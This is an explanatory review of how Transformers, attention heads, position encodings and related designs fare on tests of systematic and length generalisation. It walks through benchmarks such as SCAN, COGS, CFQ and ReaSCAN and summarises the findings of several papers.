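# Attention-based architectures for systematic generalisation: transformers, pointer networks, axial attention and MLP mixers compared

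## What systematic generalisation is and how it is tested

Systematic generalisation is correct behaviour on new combinations of parts and rules that a learner has met separately in training. In the standard example, a learner has seen the command "walk" paired with the action WALK, "walk twice" with WALK WALK, and "jump" with JUMP. When it first sees "jump twice", it should answer JUMP JUMP. People do this without thinking about it, but neural networks have often failed, even after training on "twice" with every other verb in the vocabulary.

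Researchers have tried to fix this failure by changing the training data and by changing the network's architecture, the fixed structure of calculations whose numerical values are set in training. Much of the architectural work concerns how a network lets one part of its input affect another, so that "twice" can modify "jump". The best-known method is self-attention, the core of the Transformer, on which today's large language models are based. Variants and alternatives include pointer networks, attention along the rows and columns of a grid, and networks that mix positions with fixed weights.

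### Why the examples do not settle the answer

Take a language of three verbs and one modifier, and train a learner on five of its six commands.

| Command | Correct actions | Use |
|---|---|---|
| walk | WALK | training |
| run | RUN | training |
| jump | JUMP | training |
| walk twice | WALK WALK | training |
| run twice | RUN RUN | training |
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP | held out |

One rule that fits all five training rows is translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x), as Lake and Baroni (2017) write it in *Generalization without Systematicity*. Under this rule, "twice" repeats the actions for the verb. A second rule fits the same five rows. It translates a lone verb as usual, but when "twice" appears, it gives WALK WALK if the verb is "walk" and RUN RUN if it is anything else. For "jump twice", the first rule gives JUMP JUMP and the second gives RUN RUN.

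The five rows are consistent with the odd rule, and with every other possible answer to "jump twice". If an answer may be one or two actions long, there are twelve possible answers (three of one action, nine of two), so twelve different input-output tables agree with all the training data, and eleven of them are wrong. Showing "walk twice" another thousand times would not rule out any of them. The learner's choice must therefore depend on something other than the data. This is called inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over others that fit the training data equally well.

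Researchers hold out a combination by removing it from the training data while keeping each of its parts. Testing on held-out combinations therefore checks whether the learner's inductive bias agrees with the rule the researchers had in mind.

### Where a network's preferences come from

A network first splits its input into tokens, which are words in the toy language and grid cells or image patches in other tasks. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often a few hundred long. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in one vector per token and returns a new vector for each. How a layer changes the vectors depends on its parameters, adjustable numbers that start out random. Training runs examples through the network, measures the error, and changes every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

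Some of the work inside a layer treats each token alone. The usual tool is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP: multiply the vector by a table of parameters, apply a simple non-linear function (replacing negative numbers with zero, say), and multiply by another table. If that were all, "twice" could never influence what happens to "jump". So a layer also needs token mixing, the step that moves information between positions. Very often this is a weighted sum,

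zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

where xⱼ is the vector at position j and the weight aᵢⱼ sets how much of it position i receives. Architectures differ in where the weights come from. Some compute them afresh for every input from the contents of the tokens. Others learn one fixed table, tied to the positions, and use it for every input alike.

When the weights have to be positive and add up to one, networks usually compute them with a softmax, which turns scores s₁, s₂, … into shares. The share of item i is exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Networks also commonly use a softmax to turn their final scores into probabilities over possible answers.

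An architecture can exclude some of the twelve tables before training starts. One way is equivariance, the property that rearranging the input rearranges the output in the same way: f(πx) = πf(x), where f is the network and π the rearrangement. Suppose π swaps "walk" with "jump" in the commands and WALK with JUMP in the actions. A network that is equivariant to this swap and has learned to answer WALK WALK to "walk twice" must answer JUMP JUMP to "jump twice", which rules out the other eleven tables without any extra examples.

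The drawback is that someone has to decide that "walk" and "jump" are interchangeable, since swapping "jump" with "twice" would produce nonsense. Rearranging positions raises the same issue. If shuffling the tokens only shuffles the output vectors, the network can distinguish "John loves Mary" from "Mary loves John" only by an added marker of word order.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that the mind, at the level psychology describes, cannot be a neural network of the kind then popular. Their main premise is that linguistic abilities come in clusters. Anyone who knows how to say in English that John loves the girl also knows how to say that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity, and contrast it with learning a language from an enormous phrase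 book. Someone can learn any part of a phrase book without the rest, so they might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

The classical explanation is that sentences, and the thoughts behind them, have parts. If "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases and the pattern noun phrase–verb–noun phrase is well formed, then a system that can produce one order can also produce the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that networks do not guarantee this. They single out representations that have one feature for John-as-agent and another for John-as-patient. Those two features are as unrelated as any others, so nothing explains why a system that has one should have the other. The objection still applies to any network that must learn separately what a word does in each position where it can occur.

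They also had the older argument from productivity, which is that people can in principle understand indefinitely many sentences with finite means, so sentences must be built from parts. They preferred the argument from systematicity because it does not assume that anyone's competence is unbounded, which a sceptic can deny.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects the replies. David Chalmers objected that the argument proves too much, since it would also apply to networks that implement a classical symbol system, and presumably to the brain. Others pointed out that a classical program can also recognise "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John", depending on the rules it is given. Fodor's side answered that a network can be trained to be systematic but can equally be trained not to be, so any systematicity it has is luck. Both points seem right. Neither being a network nor being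 symbolic guarantees systematicity, so one has to look at the particular assumptions built into a design.

In 1994, Robert Hadley made the requirement more precise by defining degrees of systematicity. A weakly systematic learner can recognise new sequences of familiar words. Strong systematicity requires at least that a learner can process "Mary loves John" when "Mary" has never been the subject of a training sentence.

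### Five notions of compositionality

Systematic generalisation is related to the principle of compositionality, which is that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositionality decomposed* that the principle alone is empty, because it can be satisfied by treating every sentence as a single part with its own meaning. They replaced it with five narrower notions and a test for each. For the tests they built PCFG SET, an artificial translation task in which a network reads nested instructions for editing strings and writes out the result. For example, "repeat A B C" becomes "A B C A B C".

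| Notion | What it means | How Hupkes and colleagues test it |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Recombining known parts and rules: whoever understands "brown dog" and "black cat" understands "brown cat" | Remove four pairs of adjacent functions from training, then test on them |
| Productivity | Coping with expressions longer than any in training | Train on short sequences, test on long ones |
| Substitutivity | Swapping a part for a synonym leaves the meaning of the whole unchanged | Introduce artificial synonyms and see whether the output changes |
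| Localism | A phrase's meaning depends only on its immediate parts: in 14 − (2 + 3), writing 5 for the bracket changes nothing | Compare the normal output with the output when the network must process the parts separately first |
| Overgeneralisation | Applying a rule where an exception holds, as learners of English sometimes produce "goed" | Plant exceptions in the training data and watch whether the network follows the rule anyway |

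The systematicity test removes certain pairs of functions from the training data, such as "repeat remove_second". Both functions still appear in training, and a single sequence may contain both, as long as remove_second never directly follows repeat. Productivity, also called length generalisation, is correct behaviour on inputs longer or larger than any in training.

Hupkes and colleagues point out that any model that gets unseen test items right must have assembled its answers from something in its training data. The odd rule in the toy example also has parts, so it is more useful to ask whether a network's parts and rules are the ones that generated the data than whether the network is systematic at all.

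The five notions are still in use. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applies four of them. It leaves out localism because its model is local by design and does not have to learn that property.

### Building a held-out split

Lake and Baroni turned the toy language into a full benchmark, SCAN. Its grammar generates 20,910 commands from 13 words, and each command has one correct action sequence, written using six possible actions. Besides "twice" and "thrice", the vocabulary includes "left", "right", "opposite", "around", and the connectives "and" and "after". For example, "jump around right" becomes RTURN JUMP repeated four times.

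In the add-jump split, the training set contains "jump" only as a single-word command, alongside simple and complex commands for all the other verbs. The test set contains the longer commands that include "jump". Lake and Baroni repeated the single-word command until it made up about a tenth of training presentations, so unfamiliarity with the word cannot explain a failure.

They also ran the experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command, and this time many networks did well, the best getting about 90% of the new commands right. This is probably because LTURN appears in the training answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP appears only in the answer to "jump". Two commands can therefore both be seen in training even though the network gets much more practice with the output of one than the other. One network answered "jump right and turn left twice" correctly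 but not "jump right and turn left", which suggests it hadn't learned what "and" does.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) tests generalisation without introducing a new verb. The training set for its around-right split includes many commands with "around" and many with "right", but none that combine the two, so the network must apply what it learned from "around left". SCAN still covers a very narrow domain, and Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, found that it does not always capture the kind of generalisation its designers intended.

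Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test to a fragment of English. The network reads a sentence and writes a logical form, a formula for who did what. "A hedgehog ate the cake" becomes

\*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

where the numbers are word positions counted from zero, the agent is the eater and the theme is the thing eaten. The training set of 24,155 examples has 21 kinds of gap in it, and the test set has a thousand sentences for each. The gaps fall into two classes that matter a good deal later.

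Lexical generalisation puts a known word in a new role within a familiar sentence pattern. For example, "hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, but the test includes it as an object in "The baby liked the hedgehog". This is close to Hadley's strong systematicity and to the "jump twice" example. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes it as learning to fill fixed templates.

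Structural generalisation requires a model to handle a known type of phrase in a new position. In training, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects ("Noah ate the cake on the plate"). In the test, they occur as subjects ("The cake on the table burned"). Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, define this class by structure alone, regardless of the words that fill it. The model has no familiar template to fill, and the first Transformers and recurrent networks tested on COGS scored at or near zero on such cases, though it is disputed whether they are a fair test.

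The equivariance described above does not help here, because swapping single words can turn "the cake" into "the hedgehog" but never into "the cake on the plate". Kim and Linzen therefore suggest a different remedy for each class. For the lexical cases they suggest a network that is equivariant to word swaps, since one by Gordon and colleagues had already solved SCAN's new-verb tests. For the structural cases they suggest networks that compute along a tree of phrases.

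COGS also counts deeper nesting as structural generalisation. Its training sentences nest clauses or prepositional phrases up to depth 2 ("Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced"), and its test sentences nest them to depths of 3 to 12. Since those test sentences are larger than any in training, this is better classed as a test of length generalisation.

COGS gives credit only for an output that matches the correct formula exactly. *ReCOGS* (2023) identifies three incidental details of how the formulas are written that strongly affect the scores, so a wrong answer may reflect trouble with the notation more than with the meaning.

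The splits so far each remove a combination that somebody picked by hand. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, automated the choice for CFQ, a set of 239,357 English questions, each paired with a database query that answers it. They generated the questions from rules and recorded which rules, the atoms, and which combinations of rules, the compounds, went into each. A good split then has nearly the same atoms in training and test, with compounds as different as possible. They measure the difference between two frequency distributions p and q as

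1 − Σₖ pₖ^α qₖ^(1−α)

which is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they share nothing. For atoms they set α to 0.5. For compounds they set it to 0.1, so that what counts is mainly whether a compound occurs in training at all and much less how often. Their hardest splits keep atom divergence at 0.02 and push compound divergence to about 0.7, where a random split has 0 for both. Kim and Linzen object that a split found this way may not correspond to any principled linguistic difference. In COGS one can at least name what is missing, and it is missing completely.

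The same design works on pictures. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) introduces SQOOP, in which a network answers questions about images of scattered letters and digits, such as whether there is an A left of a B. All 36 characters occur in the training questions, but in the hardest version each one appears on the left-hand side of a question with only one partner, and the test covers the other 34 partners. *Disassociating Performance from Compositional Feature Learning* (Dimitriadis and Samothrakis, 2025) uses two shapes, two colours and two actions, which make eight combinations, and trains on four of them. Three of the remaining combinations are one step away from the training combinations and the fourth is two steps away, which gives a crude measure of how new each combination is.

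### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A claim that one architecture "generalises better" than another can mean at least four things. Lake and Baroni's experiments happen to separate these meanings, and they all use the same architecture, a two-layer LSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sequence one token at a time and carries a running summary forward.

A network is more sample-efficient if it needs less data or training to reach a given accuracy. When the LSTM was trained on 1% of SCAN's commands (about 210), it got about 5% of the remaining commands right. Its accuracy rose to 54% when it was trained on 2% of the commands, and to about 93% with 4%.

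Most machine-learning scores measure success on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the LSTM got 99.7% of the others right. Those commands were new combinations of pieces that had appeared in training. For example, one was "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", and the training set contained "jump opposite right after" and "walk around right thrice" 83 times each.

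Length generalisation is the ability to handle inputs larger than those seen in training. When the same design was trained on sequences of up to 22 actions and tested on sequences of 24 or more, its score fell to 13.8%. Part of the problem was that the network ended its output too soon. Forcing it to continue to the correct length raised the score to 23.6%, and that of the best network in the experiment from 20.8% to 60.2%.

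On the held-out combinations with "jump", the LSTM scored 0.08%.

So a score of 99.7% on one of these tests predicts very little about the others, and an architecture that improves one score may not improve the rest. The tests also overlap in practice. SCAN's longer commands include pairings that never occur together in training, such as an "around … twice" joined to an "opposite … thrice", so a failure there could come from length or from recombination. And a held-out test becomes a test of sample efficiency as soon as a few of the missing combinations leak into the training data. Lake and Baroni deliberately added some composed "jump" commands to the training data of the network that had done best on "jump". A learner that had the rule for "twice" would have needed none, but this network's accuracy on the remaining commands was 38.3% with eight added, 77.8% with sixteen and 88.4% with thirty-two.

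## Self-attention: reading other positions by their content

Self-attention mixes tokens using weights computed from their contents. Earlier translation systems mostly added attention to a recurrent network. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) dropped the recurrence and called the result the Transformer. Its basic unit is the attention head.

### One head, step by step

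A head multiplies each token's vector xᵢ by three learned matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V. This gives three shorter vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. To update position i, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of every position j, including its own (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up). It divides each result by √d, where d is the number of entries in a query. A softmax turns these scores into weights, and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

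sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d

(aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂, …) = softmax(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂, …)

zᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

With all queries, keys and values stacked into tables Q, K and V, the three lines become softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

Self-attention divides each dot product by √d because vectors with more entries tend to have larger dot products. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product of two d-dimensional vectors has variance d. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where the gradients used for training are almost zero.

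For example, a head updating the token "twice" in the command "jump left twice" might use the query (2, 1, 0, 0). Since d is 4, the head divides the query's dot product with each key by √d = 2.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jump | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| left | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |
| twice | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

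The output is 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10) + 0.09 × (0, 0), or about (6.7, 2.4), so most of it comes from "jump". The layer adds this output to the token's old vector, so "twice" keeps its own content. Doubling the query would give scores of 4, 2 and 0 and weights of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Training can therefore make a head more selective by scaling up the entries in its matrices.

Keys determine where a head reads, and values determine what content it retrieves. If "run" has the same key as "jump" but a different value, replacing "jump" with "run" changes only the content that reaches "twice" and not the attention weights, which is how the rule for "twice" should behave. But the architecture does not force the two keys to match. Each word has its own vector, and no training command in SCAN's add-jump split contains both "jump" and "twice", so training never adjusts how well one word's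 query matches the other's key.

A single head blends everything it reads into one average. Vaswani and colleagues therefore ran eight heads in parallel in each layer, each with its own matrices, and combined their outputs with one more matrix. One head can then read the verb while another reads the direction. An MLP then processes each position, using the same parameters for all of them.

In cross-attention, the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another. A translation network uses it to let each output position read the whole input. When a network generates its output one token at a time, a mask sets the scores of later output positions to minus infinity. Their weights become zero, so the network can't read the tokens it has yet to predict.

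### What shared matrices make easy

Self-attention applies the same three matrices at every position. The score between "twice" and "walk" depends only on the two words' vectors, so any change training makes to that score at positions 1 and 2 also applies at positions 7 and 8. A model with a table of fixed mixing weights has a separate number for each pair of positions, so it would have to learn the match again in each place. With 512-entry token vectors and 64-entry queries, keys and values, a head's three matrices have 3 × 512 × 64 = 98,304 parameters, regardless of input length.

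This answers part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's complaint about networks in which John-as-agent and John-as-patient are unrelated features, because a head applies the same matrices to the same vector for "John" in every position. Each word has its own vector, though, so a rule learned for "walk" carries over to "jump" only to the extent that training has given the two words similar vectors.

Sharing also makes the layer permutation equivariant. If the tokens are reordered, each query still has the same scores with the same keys and sums the same weighted values, so each token's output is unchanged and moves with it. Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, writes this as Attn(PX) = P Attn(X), where the rows of X are the token vectors and P is any reordering. This bias is useful for an unordered set of objects but is a serious defect for language, because word order is lost. A mask that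 hides later tokens breaks the symmetry but gives only coarse information about distance. Most Transformers therefore add position explicitly, in one of three ways.

Absolute encodings add the same vector pᵢ to any token at position i. Vaswani and colleagues built these vectors from sines and cosines of many wavelengths, and found that learned position vectors gave about equally good translations.

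Relative encodings put the distance between two tokens into the attention score. *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations* (Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani, 2018) introduced learned vectors for each distance, while some later designs subtract a penalty that grows with distance.

Rotary encodings rotate each query and key by an angle proportional to its position, so their dot product depends on position only through the distance between them. Li finds that most open language models since 2022 use rotary encodings. Exceptions include Kimi K3, whose attention layers have no explicit position encoding and get word order indirectly from the network's recurrent layers.

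Absolute encodings weaken the sharing described above. The query becomes W_Q(xᵢ + pᵢ) and the key W_K(xⱼ + pⱼ), so their dot product has four terms, only one of which doesn't depend on position. A network can use the other three to learn a rule that works only at the positions where it was needed during training. Relative encodings allow rules that depend on the distance between positions but not on absolute position, which is one reason researchers have tried them on tests of generalisation.

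Another problem is that inputs longer than any in training contain positions the network has not been trained on. Li stresses that a formula may give a vector for position 100,000 that the network cannot use. In *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* (2022), Li and McClelland avoided this problem by giving the items in each sequence random ascending labels between 0 and 49. A five-item sequence might have the labels 3, 11, 12, 30 and 44, so short sequences could train the network on all fifty labels. Li and McClelland trained two-layer Transformers on sequences of 5 to 25 items and tested them on sequences of 26 to 50.

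When sorting objects by shape, then colour, then texture, the networks got fewer sequences entirely right as the sequences grew beyond the training lengths, but they usually made errors on less than 5% of the items. Networks with ordinary absolute encodings did worse, even at the training lengths. The first layer's head mostly read the unsorted items with the same shape as the current one, and the second layer's head read the item that should come next. So the network handled the longer sequences largely by matching content.

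### One head that finds unseen combinations

Sikarwar, Patel and Goyal (2022), in *When Can Transformers Ground and Compose*, simplified a Transformer until they could follow its whole calculation. Their task, RefEx, presents a 6 × 6 grid of coloured shapes and a command such as "red circle", and the network must pick the matching cell. The simplest version has three colours and three shapes. One split removes red circles from both the training commands and the training grids. Another keeps green squares in the training grids as distractors but never makes one the target. The network has one layer, one attention head and no MLP, and its input is 38 tokens, two for the words and 36 for the cells. It scored 100% on both splits, though the green-square split first required a change to the training data.

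The researchers wrote the token vectors by hand. The vector for a cell has a 1 for its colour and a 1 for its shape, so it is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector. Multiplying by W_Q preserves sums, and so does taking a dot product. The score between a red circle and the word "red" is therefore

score(red circle, "red") = m(red, "red") + m(circle, "red")

where m is the part of the score due to one attribute. Red squares and red cylinders train the first term. Circles of other colours train the second. A red circle gets a sensible score on its first appearance because no term in the sum belongs to the pair.

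To choose a cell, the network adds up the entries of each cell's final vector. For cell i this total is

Lᵢ = 2 + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ cⱼ

where aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from cell i to token j, and cⱼ is the sum of the entries that token j contributes. The 2 comes from the two ones in the cell's own vector. Sikarwar and colleagues found that the other cells contribute very little to the sum in the trained network, which leaves the two command words. Each word that matches the cell adds a large amount.

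Some invented numbers show how this picks out the unseen object. Let a match have a score of 2 and everything else a score of 0, and let c be 100 for the command words and 0 for the cells. For the command "red circle":

| Cell | Matching words | Weight on the two words together | Total L |
|---|---|---|---|
| red circle | 2 | 0.29 | 31 |
| red square or blue circle | 1 | 0.19 | 21 |
| green square | 0 | 0.05 | 7 |

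This works only because the head is not too sharp. The head can count matches because the 36 cells receive the weight left over from the command words, and a high match score would leave them almost none. With a match score of 10, a cell with one match would put 99.8% of its weight on the command words and a cell with two matches would put 99.9% there, so the red circle's lead would drop from about 10 percentage points to about 0.08.

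Sikarwar and colleagues collected the query-key dot products for every pair of token types into a matrix. In the learned matrix, the column for "red" has high entries in the rows for red objects, the column for "cylinder" has high entries in the rows for cylinders, and other attributes follow the same pattern. They then wrote a tidier matrix with this pattern by hand, and it got every example right in every split, which shows that matching attributes separately is enough for the task. The evidence that the trained network does this is that its matrix resembles the handwritten one. The resemblance doesn't hold in every training run, because in some runs command words ended up lowering a cell's total, which changes how the matrix should be read.

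The green squares show how easily training can undo the bias. The network did poorly on them at first, although the red circles looked like the harder case. Sikarwar and colleagues suspected that it had learned that green squares are always distractors. When they cut the number of green-square distractors by about 75% and retrained it, accuracy rose to 100%. The formula allows this mistake because m(square, "green") can become negative, which makes the word "green" count against squares, and no training command would contradict it. This is the same odd rule as in the toy language, although this network's architecture makes the intended rule easy to represent.

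One head also handled a third attribute, size, even though whether an object counts as "small" depends on the other objects in the grid. Commands that relate two objects, such as those that refer to an object of the same colour as another, needed a second layer. Accuracy on these commands was 31.9% with one layer and 99.4% with two.

### From RefEx to larger benchmarks

RefEx is a simplified piece of ReaSCAN, a benchmark in which an agent follows commands such as "walk to the small red square" by outputting a series of actions. One ReaSCAN split tests commands whose target is a red square, a combination held out of training. An LSTM scored 14.7% on this split, an earlier Transformer 58.9%, and Sikarwar and colleagues' own full-sized Transformer, GroCoT, 93.1%. They made each grid cell a separate token, applied self-attention to the command and the grid separately before the two exchanged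 information, and fixed an encoding that mixed up boxes with the objects inside them. GroCoT averaged 82.2% over ReaSCAN's seven splits, against 69.9% for the earlier Transformer. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers chose among trained models using a few examples from the held-out splits.

The lowest score, 27.3%, came from commands with one "that is" clause nested inside another. In the training data, "that is" and "and" serve the same function, so a network cannot learn the difference. When the second "that is" was replaced with "and", GroCoT gave the same answer 93% of the time. After the researchers added nested commands to the training data, the network got 85.6% of commands with one more level of nesting right.

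When GroCoT was given the target's location, it scored 99.9% on each of ReaSCAN's seven splits, so almost all the difficulty in ReaSCAN lies in finding the object. On the older benchmark gSCAN, GroCoT scored 0% when the target lay in a direction left out of training, 0% on an adverb with a single training example, and 22.9% on a new pairing of verb and adverb. Giving it the target's location made almost no difference on these three splits, because they require new combinations of actions in the output, while matching attributes finds new combinations of objects in the input.

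### Why selection blurs on larger inputs

A softmax never gives a token exactly zero weight unless a mask intervenes. If the right token's score exceeds each of the other n − 1 scores by δ, its weight is

exp(δ) / (exp(δ) + n − 1)

which is more than a half only when δ is greater than log(n − 1). To stay equally sharp, the margin has to grow with the logarithm of the number of tokens.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that a trained Transformer with a finite vocabulary can't keep this up. A finite vocabulary gives token vectors of limited size. Attention takes averages, which stay within the same limits, and the MLPs are continuous functions, so their outputs are limited too. All the scores in a head therefore lie within some fixed range δ however long the input gets, and no token's weight can exceed exp(δ)/n.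 (A penalty that grows without limit with distance escapes the proof, but it does so by favouring nearby tokens.)

How soon this matters depends on the range. Veličković and colleagues ran about 4,000 tokens of code through Google's Gemma 2B and measured an average range of 5.69 per head. With that range, one token could get at most 95% of the weight among 16 tokens, 23% among 1,000 and 7% among 4,000, and only if it were at the top of the range and all the others were at the bottom. But the widest range they found was 14.78, and a head with that range could give one token more than half the weight among 2.6 million. The theorem guarantees that every such head's attention eventually spreads out, but this may happen only at lengths no one will ever use.

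Veličković and colleagues also trained a one-head network to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention was sharp on sets of that size but became closer to uniform as the sets grew. Reading only the top-scoring token, called attention at zero temperature, would keep attention sharp, but they warn that it can lower accuracy because the top score may belong to the wrong item. The name comes from dividing the softmax's scores by a "temperature", which puts all the weight on the top score as that number approaches zero.

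Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, found two different causes of failure on large sets. One network, which compares items' priorities inside the layer and was trained on at most 16 items with a soft count, fell to 42% accuracy on sets of 4,096. The same weights read at zero temperature were right at least 99.96% of the time at every size, so the network had learned the correct comparisons but lost them in the averaging. In ordinary softmax networks, the scores themselves were off by a few thousandths of the range of priorities. Errors that small make no difference among 16 items but change the answer among thousands, and zero temperature doesn't correct them.

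Blurring limits length generalisation, but it can't explain a failure on "jump twice", which has no more tokens than "walk twice". It would affect RefEx if the grid grew. In the invented example, going from 36 cells to 3,600 would shrink the red circle's lead from 10 to about 0.2, though the circle would still have the highest total.

### A proof that attention is not compositional

Sargsyan (2026), in *Functorial Neural Architectures from Higher Inductive Types*, makes a more sweeping claim, that softmax attention is incompatible with compositionality at any length. The proof depends on a definition. A network D is "segment-independently compositional" if, wherever one cuts an input into w₁ and w₂,

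D(w₁w₂) = D(w₁) ⊕ D(w₂)

for some fixed way ⊕ of combining outputs, and if the outputs at the positions of w₁ depend on D(w₁) alone. Sargsyan's theorem is that a network with a softmax attention layer over the whole input fails this condition for generic parameters, meaning all but exceptional settings. The proof is short. Every position in w₁ gives some positive weight to every token in w₂, so changing a token in w₂ changes the vectors in w₁. The exceptions matter, since a head whose value matrix is all zeros passes nothing between positions.

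The proof is valid, but the definition requires the wrong property. In RefEx, with the grid as w₁ and the command as w₂, it would require the outputs at the grid positions to be the same whatever the command was, so a network that met the definition could not do the task. The head that scores 100% on unseen red circles succeeds because the command affects the cells. Sargsyan notes that masking attention between the segments would avoid the theorem but lose the global context that is the reason for using full attention.

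Sargsyan also grants that a Transformer may learn to approximate compositional behaviour. Training can make the influence between segments very small, though never zero, and nothing guarantees that it stays small on longer inputs, which is a reasonable worry about length generalisation. When the influence does stay small, it matters much less for tasks with discrete answers, because the network outputs the answer with the highest score, and a small enough disturbance doesn't change which answer that is.

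A second theorem concerns tasks in which different inputs mean the same thing. On the surface of a doughnut, going round loop a and then loop b is equivalent to going round b and then a, because one path can be deformed into the other. Sargsyan proves that attention can't both satisfy the equation above and give exactly equal outputs for equivalent inputs. The paper's own decoders, which draw each loop separately and join the pieces, only have to give outputs that can be deformed into each other. They would also fail if the outputs had to be exactly equal, since a followed by b is a different curve from b followed by a.

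In one of Sargsyan's experiments, networks drew paths around two touching circles, following words made of the letters a and b. They trained on words of one or two letters and were tested on words of up to ten. At ten letters, the Transformer's error per letter was 0.537, compared with 0.054 for a decoder that joins separately drawn loops. But even on two-letter words, which were in its training data, the Transformer put only 33% of its segments on the correct circle, so it had not learned even the training task. The other decoder is built to use the correct circle every time. The results suggest that built-in joining helps when the right answer consists of joined pieces.

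Sargsyan offers the general theorem as an explanation of why Transformers struggle on SCAN, COGS and CFQ. But the theorem applies to nearly every Transformer with full attention, including GroCoT, which scores 93.1% on red squares, so it can't explain why some succeed and others fail.

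## Transformer design choices that change systematic generalisation

Transformers can get very different scores on the same held-out combinations. On COGS, the benchmark in which models turn sentences into formulas, Kim and Linzen's Transformer got 35% of the test sentences right. *Making Transformers Solve Compositional Tasks* (Ontañón, Ainslie and colleagues, 2021) reports 17.7% for a smaller Transformer, and *The Devil is in the Detail* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) reports 80% for another. All three used ordinary self-attention and absolute position encodings. Whether a new architecture beats "the Transformer" may therefore depend on which Transformer it is compared with.

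### What validation on familiar data hides

Researchers often decide when to stop training by checking the network on validation data from the same distribution as the training data. Kim and Linzen checked every 500 steps and stopped once the result no longer improved. But almost any Transformer soon reaches 100% on COGS's validation sentences, while its accuracy on the held-out combinations may still be rising. When Csordás and colleagues switched off early stopping in Kim and Linzen's code and changed nothing else, accuracy on these combinations rose from 35% to 65%. With early stopping on, changing the random seed from 1 to 2 reduced that accuracy to 2.5%.

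Most of the remaining gain came from other training settings, including the starting sizes of the word and position vectors that the network adds together. Vaswani and colleagues scaled the word vectors up. Csordás and colleagues instead scaled the position vectors down and gave the word vectors a starting size independent of vocabulary size. On COGS, the original scheme scored 78%, no scaling 62% and the new scheme 80%, though all three scored 100% on validation. On the longer sequences of PCFG SET, the string-editing task, the scores were 47%, 63% and 65% in the same order.

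Validating on held-out combinations would help, but only with the right measure. On COGS and CFQ, test loss (the error that training tries to reduce) sometimes rose along with test accuracy, because the network was becoming more confident in its remaining wrong answers. In those cases, selecting the network with the lowest loss would give a less accurate one.

COGS, SCAN and PCFG SET have no validation set of held-out combinations, so Csordás and colleagues had to study the test data. This may have inflated their scores slightly. They recommend that future benchmarks provide a second, easier set of held-out examples for development.

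They also compared four versions of the architecture, with and without relative positions and with and without shared layers, which all use the same parameters.

| Test | Earlier result | Standard | Shared layers | Relative positions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCFG SET, longer sequences | 50% | 65% | 78% | unstable | 85% |
| PCFG SET, held-out function pairs | 72% | 87% | 93% | 89% | 96% |
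| COGS | 35% | 80% | 78% | 81% | 77% |
| SCAN, trained on outputs of up to 26 tokens | 0% | 30% | 21% | 72% | 100% |
| CFQ, average of three hard splits | 19% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On PCFG SET, the gap between the first two columns came largely from training for about 237 passes through the data instead of 25. A new way of mixing tokens did not contribute to the gap on any dataset. None of the changes made any real difference on CFQ's hard splits.

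### Relative positions and knowing when to stop

Transformers, like Lake and Baroni's recurrent networks, often end their output too soon on SCAN's length split. Csordás and colleagues traced the problem mainly to absolute positional encodings, which let a network learn to end sequences at the positions where the training sequences ended. Networks with relative positional encodings are much less likely to learn this.

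Relative positions help much less with new combinations than with longer sequences. In SCAN's original length split, which limits training examples to 22 actions, the networks with relative positions scored only 20%. About 80% of that test set consists of combinations that the length limit also removed from the training data, so a network that solved every command that was merely longer, but none that needed a new combination, would score about 20%.

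Ontañón and colleagues tested position encodings on twelve tasks, using small two-layer networks. One task was adding nine- or ten-digit numbers after training on numbers of up to eight digits. Networks with absolute position encodings scored 0.5%. Encoding relative distances within the input and within the output did no better, but accuracy rose to 98% when the networks also encoded the distance from each output token to each input token. The numbers were padded to a fixed length, so each digit of the answer was always the same distance from the digits it depended on.

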